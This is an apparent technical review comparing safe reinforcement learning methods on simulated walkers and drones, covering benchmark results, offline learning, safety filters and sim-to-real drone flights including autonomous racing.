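### Proofs over a fixed number of steps

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, prove that a policy avoids every obstacle for the first K steps from every state in a given start region. They do not try to prove that it stays safe indefinitely. The model of the drone's dynamics is also a neural network, so a verification program can treat the policy and the model as one long chain of calculations.

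The program takes a box of start states and, for each step, computes a larger box that contains every state the drone could reach after that step. If none of these boxes touches an obstacle, the proof is complete. Each step makes the box somewhat larger than it needs to be, so after enough steps it touches an obstacle even if the drone never would.

Wu and colleagues train the policy to slow this growth. They divide the start region into small boxes, train until the proof holds for one step, then for two, and keep returning to the boxes that came closest to failing. When one policy cannot cover the whole region, they train separate policies for the difficult parts, and they needed four for a planar drone among fixed obstacles.

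Verification showed that the new policies were safe for the first 50 steps of a 500-step episode with the planar drone, and for the first 15 with the 3D one. For policies from five other safe-learning methods, it covered at most 14 steps with the planar drone and 4 with the 3D one. The new 3D policy was only tested over the remaining 485 steps, but it was safe in every simulated flight. The best of the other methods was safe in 88 per cent of them.

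The researchers acknowledge that this is weaker than a control-invariant set. For example, at 50 steps per second, the rising drone is still below the ceiling after four steps, so a four-step proof would accept a state from which a collision is certain. A longer proof would reject that state but could still end just before another collision. But the method needs no certified region or backup policy, and it can handle obstacles that move in a known way.

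### Why foot contact is harder

None of these papers tests a two-legged walker, but their assumptions suggest why one would be difficult. Yun and colleagues require equations of motion that are locally Lipschitz, which roughly means that two nearby states can move apart no faster than in proportion to the distance between them. A footfall violates this condition. Two walkers can be in almost the same position, each with a foot coming down at 0.5 m/s, but with one foot touching the ground and the other a millimetre above it. An instant later, the first foot has stopped and the second is still moving at 0.5 m/s.

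Simulators can soften the impact so that the foot slows down over a short distance. The equations are then smooth enough in principle, but they change extremely quickly during contact, so a "sufficiently fast" control rate could be far above Walker2D's 125 commands per second. The proof would also apply only to the softened ground, not to a real floor.

The projection layer would also have trouble. It relies on estimating how a small change in the current command would alter each point of the return flight. For a drone in the air, the estimate is good. For a walker, a slightly different torque may make a foot land one step later, or slip where it would have held, and everything after that changes. A walker moving at 2.3 m/s probably needs several footsteps to stop, so its return would contain several moments where this could happen.

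Certifying a safe region for the walker may be easier than proving that the walker can reach it. Standing still with both feet flat could serve the same purpose as hovering, as long as the feet neither slip nor lift.

The other methods would face a similar problem. Feng and colleagues say their approach scales poorly to tasks with many contacts because it draws training states from the whole state space. Many random states of a walker would have a leg below the floor. In the step-by-step proofs of Wu and colleagues, a box of states might include some where a foot is planted and others where it is still in the air. The next box would have to cover both outcomes, and the boxes would grow faster with every footfall. Even if a proof could cover 15 time steps, that would be only 0.12 seconds of Walker2D, less than one stride.

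Yun and colleagues suggest that engineers could use their method without exact equations by taking estimates from a simulator that can calculate derivatives and adding safety margins to allow for errors in those estimates. They leave this for future work, and their proof does not directly apply to it. For a walker, the margins would have to cover the largest error that any footfall could cause.

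## Walkers and drones tested with the same safe-learning methods

Most of the experiments so far tested either a walker or a drone, each with its own limits and usually its own algorithms, so they don't show whether a method that is safe on one robot is also safe on the other. Two benchmark suites give some evidence, because each runs the same set of algorithms on both kinds of robot. In the first, which trains policies by trial and error, the safest methods on the walker were usually not the safest on the drone. In the second, which trains policies from recorded data, two methods were safe on both robots, but three others that were safe on the walker broke the limits on the drone.

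### A walker that cannot fall and a drone that hovers by default

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compares eight algorithms on nine robots, including a walker and a quadrotor. Unlike Walker2D, the walker moves in three dimensions and has ten motors, including three at each hip so that it can turn. The simulator holds its torso at a fixed height, so it cannot collapse and the policy has much less balancing to do than in Walker2D. The drone is also easier to fly than most. The simulator supplies enough upward force to cancel its weight, and the policy controls only the extra thrust at each propeller, so a motionless drone keeps hovering when the policy outputs zeros.

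In the Goal task, the robot heads for a target, and a new target appears elsewhere when it arrives. It earns reward for getting closer and a bonus for each target reached. It can pass through the eight hazards in the area but incurs a cost for doing so. A harder version replaces the hazards with "ghosts" that drift towards the robot. In three other tasks, the robot pushes a ball, chases moving targets or keeps them out of a protected circle.

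All eight algorithms use the same size of network. TRPO itself ignores the cost, and the other seven build on it. Three of them are familiar from earlier experiments: the Lagrangian method, CPO and the safety layer, which replaces commands that it predicts to be unsafe. The other four work as follows:

- **FAC** is a Lagrangian method in which a network chooses a different penalty weight for each state.
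- **IPO** adds a penalty that grows as the average cost approaches the limit.
- **PCPO** is a variant of CPO that first improves the reward, then moves the policy back towards the limit.
- **USL** learns the long-term cost of commands with a neural network and adjusts each command in small steps to reduce it.

The cost limit was zero. The drone trained for 6 million steps and the walker for 30 million, with two seeds each.

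### The safest method depends on the robot

The table gives the average return and cost per episode in the Goal task with hazards, from the results in *GUARD*. Rank 1 is the lowest cost.

| Algorithm | Walker: return, cost | Drone: return, cost | Cost rank: walker, drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | 33.8, 3.37 | 17.5, 1.05 | 1, 5 |
| FAC | 42.6, 4.44 | 17.0, 1.09 | 2, 6 |
| IPO | 7.3, 6.71 | 15.7, 0.89 | 3, 3 |
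| CPO | 51.9, 8.04 | 18.4, 1.02 | 4, 4 |
| TRPO | 56.7, 9.81 | 19.6, 1.68 | 5, 8 |
| USL | 57.1, 9.95 | 17.4, 1.12 | 6, 7 |
| PCPO | 55.0, 10.04 | 5.0, 0.23 | 7, 2 |
| Safety layer | 40.0, 12.74 | 11.0, 0.20 | 8, 1 |

The safety layer had the highest cost on the walker and the lowest on the drone. Compared with TRPO, it raised the walker's cost by 30 per cent and cut the drone's by 88 per cent. The Lagrangian method cut the walker's cost by 66 per cent but the drone's by only 38 per cent. The correlation between the two cost rankings is −0.38, so there is no sign that they agree, but eight algorithms are too few to show that they run in opposite directions.

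Four of the drone's costs lie between 1.02 and 1.12, and with only two seeds, the order of those four methods could easily be chance. The safety layer's result is more reliable because it recurs in the other tasks. Across all five comparisons (Goal with hazards, Goal with ghosts, and the three other tasks), the safety layer had the highest cost on the walker four times and the lowest or second-lowest on the drone every time. The Lagrangian method had the lowest cost on the walker in four of the five but never ranked better than fifth on the drone.

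A robot can also keep its cost low by doing very little. PCPO's drone earned only a quarter of TRPO's return, which may largely explain its low cost. The safety layer's drone earned 56 per cent of TRPO's return at 12 per cent of its cost, so inactivity alone is unlikely to explain its lower cost. In the task of defending a circle, however, it had zero cost but the lowest return of the eight.

The drone also had less danger to avoid. Although TRPO ignores hazards, its cost was only 1.68 with the drone, compared with 9.81 with the walker.

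### Legs or the number of motors

Zhao and colleagues attribute the safety layer's mixed results to its linear model, which predicts the next cost as

next cost ≈ current cost + g(s) · a

where a is the command and g(s) is a list of numbers, one per motor, that a network calculates from the state s. The model assumes that doubling a command doubles its effect on the cost. This is a reasonable approximation for a drone but a poor one for a walker, whose response to a torque depends on whether its foot is on the ground.

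The results for the other robots suggest that foot contact is only part of the explanation. In the Goal task, the safety layer cut TRPO's cost by 53 to 98 per cent on the four robots with at most four commands (a point robot, a swimmer, a three-joint arm and the drone). It cut the cost by only 6 per cent on a six-joint arm, which has a fixed base and no feet. It raised the cost on all four robots with legs, almost sixfold for the four-legged ant. More motors therefore seem to make the linear model less useful, and legs may reduce its usefulness further.

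These differences also explain an apparent contradiction in the paper. It reports in one passage that the safety layer and USL can reduce cost better than the other methods, but ranks them last in another. The second ranking is based on an average over a point robot and an ant, and the ant's cost under the safety layer was very high. The two robots are so different that their average is a poor guide to the results for either one.

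### Learning from recordings

A policy trained by trial and error breaks the rules many times before it improves. Offline learning avoids this by training on a fixed set of recorded episodes, which list the states, commands, rewards and costs. The robot does not move during training, so training cannot damage it.

The risk comes later, when the finished policy first runs. A learning algorithm may overestimate the value of a command missing from the recordings, and it cannot detect the mistake without new trials. Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded commands. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that small errors matter more in estimated cost than in estimated reward. Underestimating the cost can make a policy unsafe, and overestimating it can make the policy too cautious to do the task.

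They released a collection called DSRL, with recordings for 38 tasks. Three of them concern a walker or a drone:

| Task | Recorded episodes | Maximum steps per episode | Highest recorded cost | Cost limits tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2dVelocity | 2,729 | 1,000 | 300 | 20, 40, 80 |
| DroneRun | 1,990 | 200 | 140 | 10, 20, 40 |
| DroneCircle | 1,923 | 300 | 100 | 10, 20, 40 |

The walker's recordings contain at most about six hours of simulated walking. Liu and colleagues produced them by training safe-learning algorithms through trial and error under many different cost limits, so the recordings include plenty of violations. Collecting the same data on a physical robot would have required letting those violations happen.

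Walker2dVelocity is the speed-limit task described earlier. The drone tasks come from *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), where the policy sets the speeds of a quadrotor's four rotors. In DroneRun, the drone flies along a corridor and incurs a cost for crossing a side boundary or exceeding a speed limit. In DroneCircle, it is rewarded for flying clockwise quickly and close to a circle, and incurs a cost for leaving the zone between two boundaries.

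To compare tasks, Liu and colleagues rescale both scores:

normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = C / b

Here R and C are the policy's average return and cost, r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest returns recorded for the task, and b is the cost limit. A normalised cost of up to 1 counts as safe. The published figure is an average over the three limits, which can hide a violation. Suppose a walker exceeds the speed limit on 30 steps per episode whatever the cost limit. Its normalised costs are 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, which average 0.875. The walker would count as safe in the table, although it exceeded the strictest cost limit by 50%.

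### Seven offline methods on the three tasks

Liu and colleagues tested seven methods with three seeds and 20 test episodes for each limit. BC-All imitates all the recordings, and BC-Safe imitates only episodes that met the limit. CDT is a sequence model that predicts the next command from recent history, a target return and the remaining cost allowance. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag estimate the value of commands close to the recorded ones and subtract a weighted cost. CPQ penalises unsafe commands using deliberately high cost estimates, and COptiDICE reweights the recordings towards the states and commands that would be common under a good policy.

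| Method | Walker2dVelocity: reward, cost | DroneRun: reward, cost | DroneCircle: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.79, 3.88 | 0.24, 2.13 | 0.72, 3.03 |
| BC-Safe | 0.79, 0.04 | 0.28, 0.74 | 0.56, 0.57 |
| CDT | 0.78, 0.06 | 0.63, 0.79 | 0.63, 0.98 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.79, 0.17 | 0.72, 5.54 | 0.80, 3.07 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.86, 3.10 | 0.42, 2.47 | 0.78, 3.68 |
| CPQ | 0.04, 0.21 | 0.33, 3.52 | −0.22, 1.28 |
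| COptiDICE | 0.12, 0.74 | 0.67, 4.15 | 0.26, 1.02 |

Five of the seven methods kept their average cost within the limit on the walker, but only BC-Safe and CDT did so on the drone tasks. Gronauer's rule for comparing algorithms is that a safe one beats an unsafe one, and the higher return wins between two safe ones. Applied to three of the methods, it gives these ranks:

| Method | Walker2dVelocity | DroneRun | DroneCircle |
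|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | Joint 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| BCQ-Lag | Joint 1st | 3rd | 3rd |
| CDT | 3rd | 1st | 1st |

CDT ranked last on the walker and first on DroneRun, but its walker reward was only 0.01 below that of the other two methods. On that evidence, the three are equally good for the walker. BCQ-Lag changed much more, with an average cost of 17 per cent of the limit on the walker and 554 per cent on DroneRun, so choosing it for a drone based on its walker results would have been a serious mistake.

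BCQ-Lag's other results contradict the idea that it suits walking but not flying. On the four other robots with speed limits in the walker's simulator, its cost was between 4.15 and 18.21 times the limit, and the paper does not explain why the walker was the exception. On Bullet-Safety-Gym's CarRun task, it stayed well within the limit, with a cost of 0.15.

The walker and drone tasks also use different physics engines and episode lengths. Liu and colleagues found that several methods broke the limits in Safety-Gymnasium's circle tasks but respected them in Bullet-Safety-Gym's almost identical ones. They suggest that Bullet-Safety-Gym's shorter episodes and longer time steps make learning easier. More methods failed on the drone than on the walker, even though this difference would have favoured the drone and its limits were proportionally looser. DroneRun allowed violations on 5 to 20 per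 cent of the steps, compared with 2 to 8 per cent for the walker.

### Different rankings on the same drone

The ranking of the methods can change with the task even when the robot stays the same. Gronauer trained policies by trial and error on both drone tasks, using four seeds and the best settings found for each algorithm. The table shows returns as a share of TRPO's return when the limit was not enforced.

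| Algorithm | DroneCircle: return, cost | DroneRun: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, Lagrangian | 75%, 0.93 | 18%, 1.60 |
| CPO | 43%, 0.99 | 35%, 0.96 |

The Lagrangian method was clearly better than CPO on DroneCircle, as it was for the walker in OmniSafe's speed-limit results. On DroneRun, however, the Lagrangian method broke the limit and CPO did not. The ranking therefore differed between the walker's task and DroneRun, even though both include a speed limit.

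Gronauer notes that policies in the Run tasks exceed the cost limit after only a few updates, so they must reduce cost sharply early in training. This may put the Lagrangian method at a disadvantage, since its penalty weight takes time to grow. He also found that no single configuration met the limits well on every task. A fair test on a new robot therefore has to include retuning each algorithm.

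### When the recordings contain almost no violations

Researchers still use the DSRL recordings. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests a method on all 38 tasks, and *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the LSPC method, uses the same three cost limits for each task. But a company would probably stop a real robot before it did damage, so the company's recordings would contain few violations to learn from.

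Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, recreate this situation by deleting the violations from the recordings and keeping only 100 unsafe samples per task for checking. The remaining data still contain states that are safe for the moment but lead to an unavoidable violation, like a drone climbing too fast below a ceiling. Their method, PROCO, tries to identify such states in four stages:

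1. A language model reads a description of the safety rule and the robot's observations. It then writes a short program that labels states as safe or unsafe, slightly more strictly than the rule requires.
2. The program has to flag all 100 unsafe samples and between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe ones. If it fails, the language model receives the percentages and tries again, up to ten times.
3. Neural networks trained on the recordings predict where the current policy's commands, with some random noise added, would take the robot. If any of five networks predicts an unsafe state, the step counts as a violation.
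4. An existing offline algorithm learns from these simulated violations which states to avoid.

For the walker, the language model first set the program's threshold 5 per cent below the speed limit, which caught 98 of the 100 unsafe samples. A margin of 10 per cent caught 99, so the model raised it to 15 per cent, which flags any speed of at least 1.99 m/s. The program missed some violations at first because the walker observes its speed at the end of a step, which can differ from its speed during the step. With the wider margin, a walker that always stays just below 1.99 m/s earns at most about 2,990 points, roughly 10 per cent less than one moving exactly at the real limit.

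Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline algorithms and tested them on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with three seeds each. In these tests, a normalised cost of 1 means ten violating steps per episode.

| Algorithm | Walker without PROCO: reward, cost | Walker with PROCO: reward, cost | Safe tasks out of 17, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 0.80, 0.00 | 0.50, 2.08 | 2, 8 |
| CAPS | 0.78, 0.39 | 0.53, 2.83 | 1, 12 |
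| FISOR | 0.15, 5.71 | 0.09, 0.58 | 0, 15 |

Over all the tasks, PROCO greatly improved safety but reduced average reward by between half and almost three-quarters. On the walker, it made two of the three algorithms less safe and also lowered their reward. One of these, LSPC, went from no violations to about 21 violating steps per episode. The third algorithm, FISOR, became safe, but its reward was close to the lowest in the recordings.

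Xue and colleagues prove that if the original algorithm estimates a recorded state to be unsafe, adding PROCO cannot change that estimate to safe. They also write that the resulting policy will be no less safe than one trained without PROCO, but their walker results contradict this. The proof covers only estimates for recorded states, and a policy can still choose commands that lead to other states. One possible reason for the walker results is that the stricter threshold marked some good, fast walking as dangerous and pushed the policy towards commands that the data covered less well.

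A policy trained on recordings without violations can still be unsafe. One that copied the walker's altered, violation-free data exceeded the speed limit on about 27 steps per episode. BC-Safe had almost no violations in the original DSRL test, probably because it copied whole episodes that met the limit, whereas the altered data still included the moments before a violation, when the walker was speeding up.

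None of the 17 tasks involves a drone. In a separate demonstration, the four-legged ant had to circle between two boundaries, much as the drone does in DroneCircle, and FISOR with PROCO had no violations. A drone would be a harder test of the language model's program because its stopping distance grows with the square of its speed. A fixed margin in metres would be too small at high speed or needlessly large at low speed, unless the program also accounted for speed or the learned predictions compensated for it.

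## From the simulator to a real drone

Almost all the results so far come from simulators, where a crash does no damage and the physics is exactly what the programmer wrote. Several groups have flown their learned quadrotor policies on real drones, usually with no further training. Lap times in these flights closely matched the simulated ones, but tracking errors were larger than in simulation, and simulated crash rates predicted real ones poorly.

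### Training choices that mattered in flight

Chen and colleagues trained a policy with PPO and flew it on a Crazyflie. They changed one part of the training at a time, found five choices that mattered, and called the combined recipe SimpleFlight.

Two of them already improved the policy in simulation. The policy observes its velocity, and it receives its attitude as a rotation matrix rather than as a quaternion, which has only four numbers. Using the quaternion worsened tracking by about 64 per cent, probably because any description of attitude with so few numbers has jumps, and networks learn poorly across jumps. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return, and the critic learned better when it received the elapsed time as an input. Giving the time to the policy as well made long flights less accurate, because they lasted longer than the flights in training.

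The other three choices helped the policy cope with real hardware. One is a smoothness reward, which shrinks as the difference between successive commands grows. With it, the average error on a figure-eight was 1.6, 2.8 and 5.1 centimetres at top speeds of 0.6, 1.6 and 2.5 m/s. Discouraging large commands instead of sudden changes roughly doubled these errors. Passing the commands through a smoothing filter failed at every speed.

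Larger batches of training data also kept improving the real flights after the simulated results had stopped improving, so the simulated score alone would not have shown this benefit.

The last choice was to measure the drone's physical properties and use those values in the simulator. To see which properties mattered, Chen and colleagues set each one 30 per cent too high, trained a policy, and flew it at the middle speed. They then repeated the test while randomly varying the wrong value by up to 30 per cent during training.

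| Property set too high | Error in flight | Error with random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Failed | Failed |
| Thrust at a given rotor speed | 10.7 cm | 3.5 cm |
| Moment of inertia | 4.1 cm | 4.6 cm |
| Motor response time | 3.6 cm | 4.4 cm |

With correct values and no variation, the error was 2.8 centimetres. A wrong mass is so harmful because a policy trained on a simulated drone 30 per cent heavier than the real one learns to hover with 30 per cent too much thrust. The real drone would then accelerate upward at 2.9 m/s² until the policy reacted to the height error.

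Random variation rescued the policy with the wrong thrust value, but varying any one of the correctly measured properties by 30 per cent raised the error to between 5.0 and 6.6 centimetres.

### Tracking errors on the Crazyflie

Chen and colleagues compared SimpleFlight with two other learned policies on the same drone. Like SimpleFlight, DATT commands thrust and body rates, and it estimates outside disturbances during flight. Fly sets the rotor speeds directly. The table gives average errors in centimetres.

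| Path | SimpleFlight | DATT | Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure-eight, 0.6 m/s | 1.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Figure-eight, 1.6 m/s | 2.8 | Failed | 18.1 |
| Figure-eight, 2.5 m/s | 5.1 | Failed | 28.2 |
| Random smooth curves | 3.2 | 8.1 | 28.9 |
| Pentagram, 0.5 m/s | 2.4 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Pentagram, 1 m/s | 4.5 | 14.6 | Failed |
| Random zigzags | 5.2 | 11.4 | Failed |

SimpleFlight was the only one of the three methods to complete every path, and its error was less than half that of either of the others. It had trained only on random curves and zigzags, not on the figure-eights or pentagrams. DATT's error for the zigzags leaves out several failed attempts.

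Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the three policies came from different simulators and receive different inputs. They retrained DATT for this drone but used Fly as its developers had released it. They also compared SimpleFlight with a carefully tuned MPC controller on a larger drone. SimpleFlight's error was lower on four of the seven paths, the same on one, and slightly higher on two.

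In simulation, SimpleFlight's errors on the three figure-eights were 0.2, 0.6 and 2.4 centimetres. The real errors were about eight, five and two times as large. Faster flight was less accurate in both settings, but a 2-centimetre safety margin at 1.6 m/s would have seemed generous in simulation while being smaller than the average error in real flight.

These errors measure only horizontal distance, so they don't show how well the drone would stay below a ceiling. Chen and colleagues also flew only one of their three trained policies, picked at random, so the flights don't show how much the result depends on the seed.

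### Training with a safety filter

Methods with a safety proof are often tested only in simulation. Examples are the ceiling method by Yun and colleagues and the hover controller built from pre-certified settings in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control* (Zahed, Tsai and colleagues, 2026).

An exception is the work of Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*. They used a safety filter based on MPC. A policy trained without the filter may keep pushing against a limit while the filter keeps pulling it back, which makes the flight jerky. They therefore made three changes to PPO's training:

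1. The filter corrects unsafe commands during training as well as in flight.
2. The policy loses reward in proportion to the square of each correction.
3. Every episode begins in a state from which the filter can find a safe flight.

The reward for each step is

r = exp(−2d²) − α‖u − u_safe‖²

where d is the distance to the target point in metres, u is the policy's command, u_safe is the filtered command, and α sets the weight of the penalty. A drone exactly on target earns 1 point per step.

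In the hardware test, a Crazyflie had to fly a figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. It was allowed to move up to 0.95 metres from the centre in each direction, apparently 5 centimetres less than the path required, and to tilt up to 14 degrees. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared three versions of their method with ordinary PPO and with PPO that lost 1 point per violation. Each of the five flew five times with the filter on. The return below excludes the penalties and can reach 375.

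| Training | Violating steps in training | Return in flight |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 47.7% ± 14.6 | 263.5 ± 7.7 |
| PPO with violation penalty | 14.3% ± 12.8 | 311.7 ± 4.4 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 11.9% ± 10.9 | 314.2 ± 9.7 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 6.3% ± 7.5 | 316.1 ± 1.4 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 2.7% ± 3.0 | 305.5 ± 0.8 |

The strongest penalty cut training violations about 17-fold compared with PPO and 5-fold compared with PPO with a violation penalty, but its return was lower than that of the penalized PPO. The version with the highest return cut violations about 8-fold and 2-fold, respectively.

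All of these violations happened in the simulator, where the policies trained. The published flight results include returns and jerkiness but no count of violations. They show that a policy flies better under a filter if it has trained with one. A return of 316 corresponds to a steady distance of about 29 centimetres from the target, compared with 42 centimetres for ordinary PPO.

The filter's guarantee was also weaker on the real drone. It depends on a bound on how far the drone's next state can differ from the model's prediction. The largest error measured on the real drone was 0.127, about six times the figure for a separate, more detailed simulation. The researchers treated the largest errors as outliers and set the bound at 0.052, so the guarantee does not cover those errors. They also let the filter exceed the limits slightly, with a penalty, whenever it could find no fully safe solution.

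### Attitude limits while hovering

In Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the safety component is learned and needs no model. One network proposes a command that maximises reward and ignores the limits. A second network, the safety modulator, adds a correction. It learns to keep

½‖correction‖² + λ × predicted cost

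as small as possible, where λ is the adjustable weight from the Lagrangian method. The aim is to spare the first network from having to trade reward against safety.

The drone had to hover at a height of 1.5 metres with roll, pitch and yaw each within 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Each step added 1 to the cost for every angle outside that range, and the cost limit was 50. The paper's formula has the inequality reversed, which must be a misprint, because a level drone would then collect 3,000 violations in a 1,000-step episode. SAC with the ordinary Lagrangian method failed to learn the task in simulation.

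Qi and colleagues then tested their policy and plain SAC five times each on a real Crazyflie.

| Violations per test | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 95.0 | 242.2 ± 10.7 |
| With safety modulator | 20.4 | 20.2 | 7.2 | 47.8 ± 4.4 |

The 80 per cent reduction is large, but it cannot show that the modulator beats other safety methods, because SAC's reward did not include the angle limits. Nearly half of the reduction came from yaw, and turning on the spot does not put a quadrotor in more danger. A tilt of 11 degrees is not dangerous in itself either.

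### What five flights can establish

Five flights are enough to detect a large difference. The gap between 242 and 48 violations and the 53-point gap between ordinary PPO and the best filter-trained policy are both many times the spread between tests. But that policy's 4.4-point lead over PPO with a violation penalty could easily be due to chance.

Five tests are too few to establish that the hovering drone meets its limit of 50 violations. If the reported spread is a standard deviation, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 53, and roughly three tests in ten would exceed the limit.

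Such small samples provide almost no information about rare failures. After five flights without a crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the crash rate is still 45 per cent. Getting that limit below 1 per cent takes 299 flights without a crash, and those flights would need to cover the range of conditions the drone will meet.

### Racing drones: speed and finishing

Drone racing provides longer flight records, but it rewards speed, and a drone that crashes usually loses only a heat. In 2022, the University of Zurich's Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots. According to New Atlas' *For the first time, AI dominates humanity's best in a real-world sport*, Swift learned the track in under an hour of simulation, equivalent to a month of flying. The team then adjusted the policy with data from real flights to account for turbulence and poor images.

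Delft University of Technology's system needed no such retraining of its policy. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a 966-gram drone with one camera and a small network that commands the motors directly, 500 times a second. In April 2025 it won the main time trial in Abu Dhabi, flying two laps of an 11-gate track. Its fastest run at the event took 16.56 seconds, in a race against a human pilot, and its top speed was 28 m/s, or about 100 km/h. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes the system of another team at the same event, which reached 43 km/h in the time trial and still won podium places.

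The Delft drone also beat three human champions in a knockout tournament. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three in their races against the drone. The drone has no finishing time in the final either, which it won without completing the course.

Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks with different balances between speed and caution. They ran each one 100 times in simulation with the drone's properties varied by 30 per cent. The average simulated lap times closely matched the real ones. All the networks finished about 90 per cent of their simulated runs, but the real record was less even:

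| Network | Best time | Real flights completed | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| M23, cautious | About 23 s | 38 of 43 | 76 to 95% |
| M17, fast | About 17 s | 5 of 7 | 36 to 92% |

The ranges are 95 per cent intervals, and they overlap too much to conclude that the faster network is less reliable. Seven flights give little information about a policy's reliability, even one that won a time trial.

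Bahnam and colleagues explain that the simulator misjudged crashes because it left out errors in the drone's estimate of its own position. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science in *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that training did not simulate vision. The policy learned from simulated states, but in flight it had to use estimates made from camera images. Live Science also reports that the drone had no preloaded map, but the published method relies on the known positions of the gates.

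At the next Abu Dhabi championship, in January 2026, the team from the technology institute TII set the fastest lap, at 12.03 seconds. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that the human champion MinChan Kim still won the best-of-nine final. Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي* reports that the score was tied at four races each when the TII drone hit a gate and could not recover. A researcher on the team said that Kim, unlike their drone, could recover after a fall. In a race between four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost at once, a third spun off course, and one finished.

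In the AI Grand Prix, a 2026 contest with identical drones, the teams did not know the exact gate positions beforehand. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that one team's drone flew into the first gate at full speed. A Czech team's drone found each gate in turn and passed through it slowly. The team came ninth of fifteen in the semi-final and qualified for the final, although it had put two of its four drones out of action.

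### Where the simulator and the flight differ

**Delay.** The Delft drone's images were about 17 milliseconds old by the time the computer had processed them, and at top speed the drone covers 48 centimetres in that time. A gate is 1.5 metres wide and the drone about 30 centimetres, which leaves 60 centimetres on each side. The system therefore works out where the drone was when the camera took the picture, then uses newer motion readings to update the estimate. In simulation, this cut the position error from 29 to 10 centimetres. SimpleFlight's errors on the figure-eights also roughly doubled when Chen and colleagues sent 50 commands per second instead of 100.

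**Motor response.** The simulator needs a motor model, though a rough one may be enough. A 30 per cent error in the motor response time made little difference to SimpleFlight, but when Kunapuli and colleagues left motor delay and motor limits out of the simulator altogether, their policy's error rose to 86 centimetres.

A battery's voltage falls as it discharges, so the same motor command produces less thrust, and a policy that flies well on a full battery may sink or drift on a low one. SimpleFlight was most sensitive to thrust and one other property. Bahnam and colleagues varied the maximum rotor speed by 15 to 40 per cent in training, which should cover part of this effect.

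At racing speeds, drag grows steeply and the air moving past the propellers changes their thrust. The Delft simulator included both effects, but on the fastest lap the measured forces sometimes differed from the model by more than 30 per cent. The network still finished, probably because its training had varied many of the properties by 45 per cent or more. This is consistent with the finding that random variation made SimpleFlight less accurate, because Chen and colleagues could measure a small, slow drone well, whereas nobody had an accurate model of the racing drone at 100 km/h.

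**State estimation.** The policy acts on a position estimated from the drone's sensors. Hard manoeuvres and vibration pushed the Delft drone's accelerometer past its limit of 16 g, and the false readings caused several crashes. The team then compared the readings with the accelerations predicted by the flight model, and used the predictions when the two differed by more than 22 m/s². M17 completed two of four flights without this correction and all three with it. This is encouraging, but three flights are too few to be sure the correction helped, because a drone that crashes on half its flights would still complete three in a row one time in eight.

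Electrical interference also spoiled between 8 and 75 per cent of the camera images in ten recorded flights, two of which ended in crashes. Knocks shifted the camera on its flexible mount, and a 2-degree shift moves the apparent position of a gate 5 metres away by 17 centimetres.

The Crazyflie experiments avoided most of these problems because cameras in the laboratory tracked the drone and supplied its position. The results therefore apply to drones with a very accurate position estimate.

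### Walker2D has no body to transfer to

Policies trained in Walker2D cannot be tested this way, because nobody has built the robot that Walker2D simulates. Measuring the real drone's properties helped SimpleFlight work, but Walker2D has no physical robot to measure. Randomly varying the simulated properties has the same problem, because a range of foot friction is realistic only for a particular foot and floor.

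Walker2D's reward also does not discourage abrupt commands. The walker could switch all six joints between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other at every step, which real motors would not tolerate. SimpleFlight, by contrast, needed a reward for smoothness to fly accurately.

Researchers who want a policy for a real two-legged robot train it on a model of that robot. The Farama Foundation, whose maintainers call the old bodies unrealistic, gives the example of the ROBOTIS OP3, a small commercial humanoid. A user loads the OP3 model into the three-dimensional Humanoid task and sets the height range that counts as standing to 0.275 to 0.5 metres. The Unitree G1 in the Artificial Analysis benchmark is also a model of a commercial robot.

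A realistic body model is not enough on its own. The foundation's example sets the penalties for effort and hard contact to zero for early experiments, and a policy trained that way could strain the motors as much as any Walker2D gait. But when the model is based on an existing robot, a researcher can at least measure the real motors, add the missing delays and penalties to the simulation, and count how often the real robot falls.
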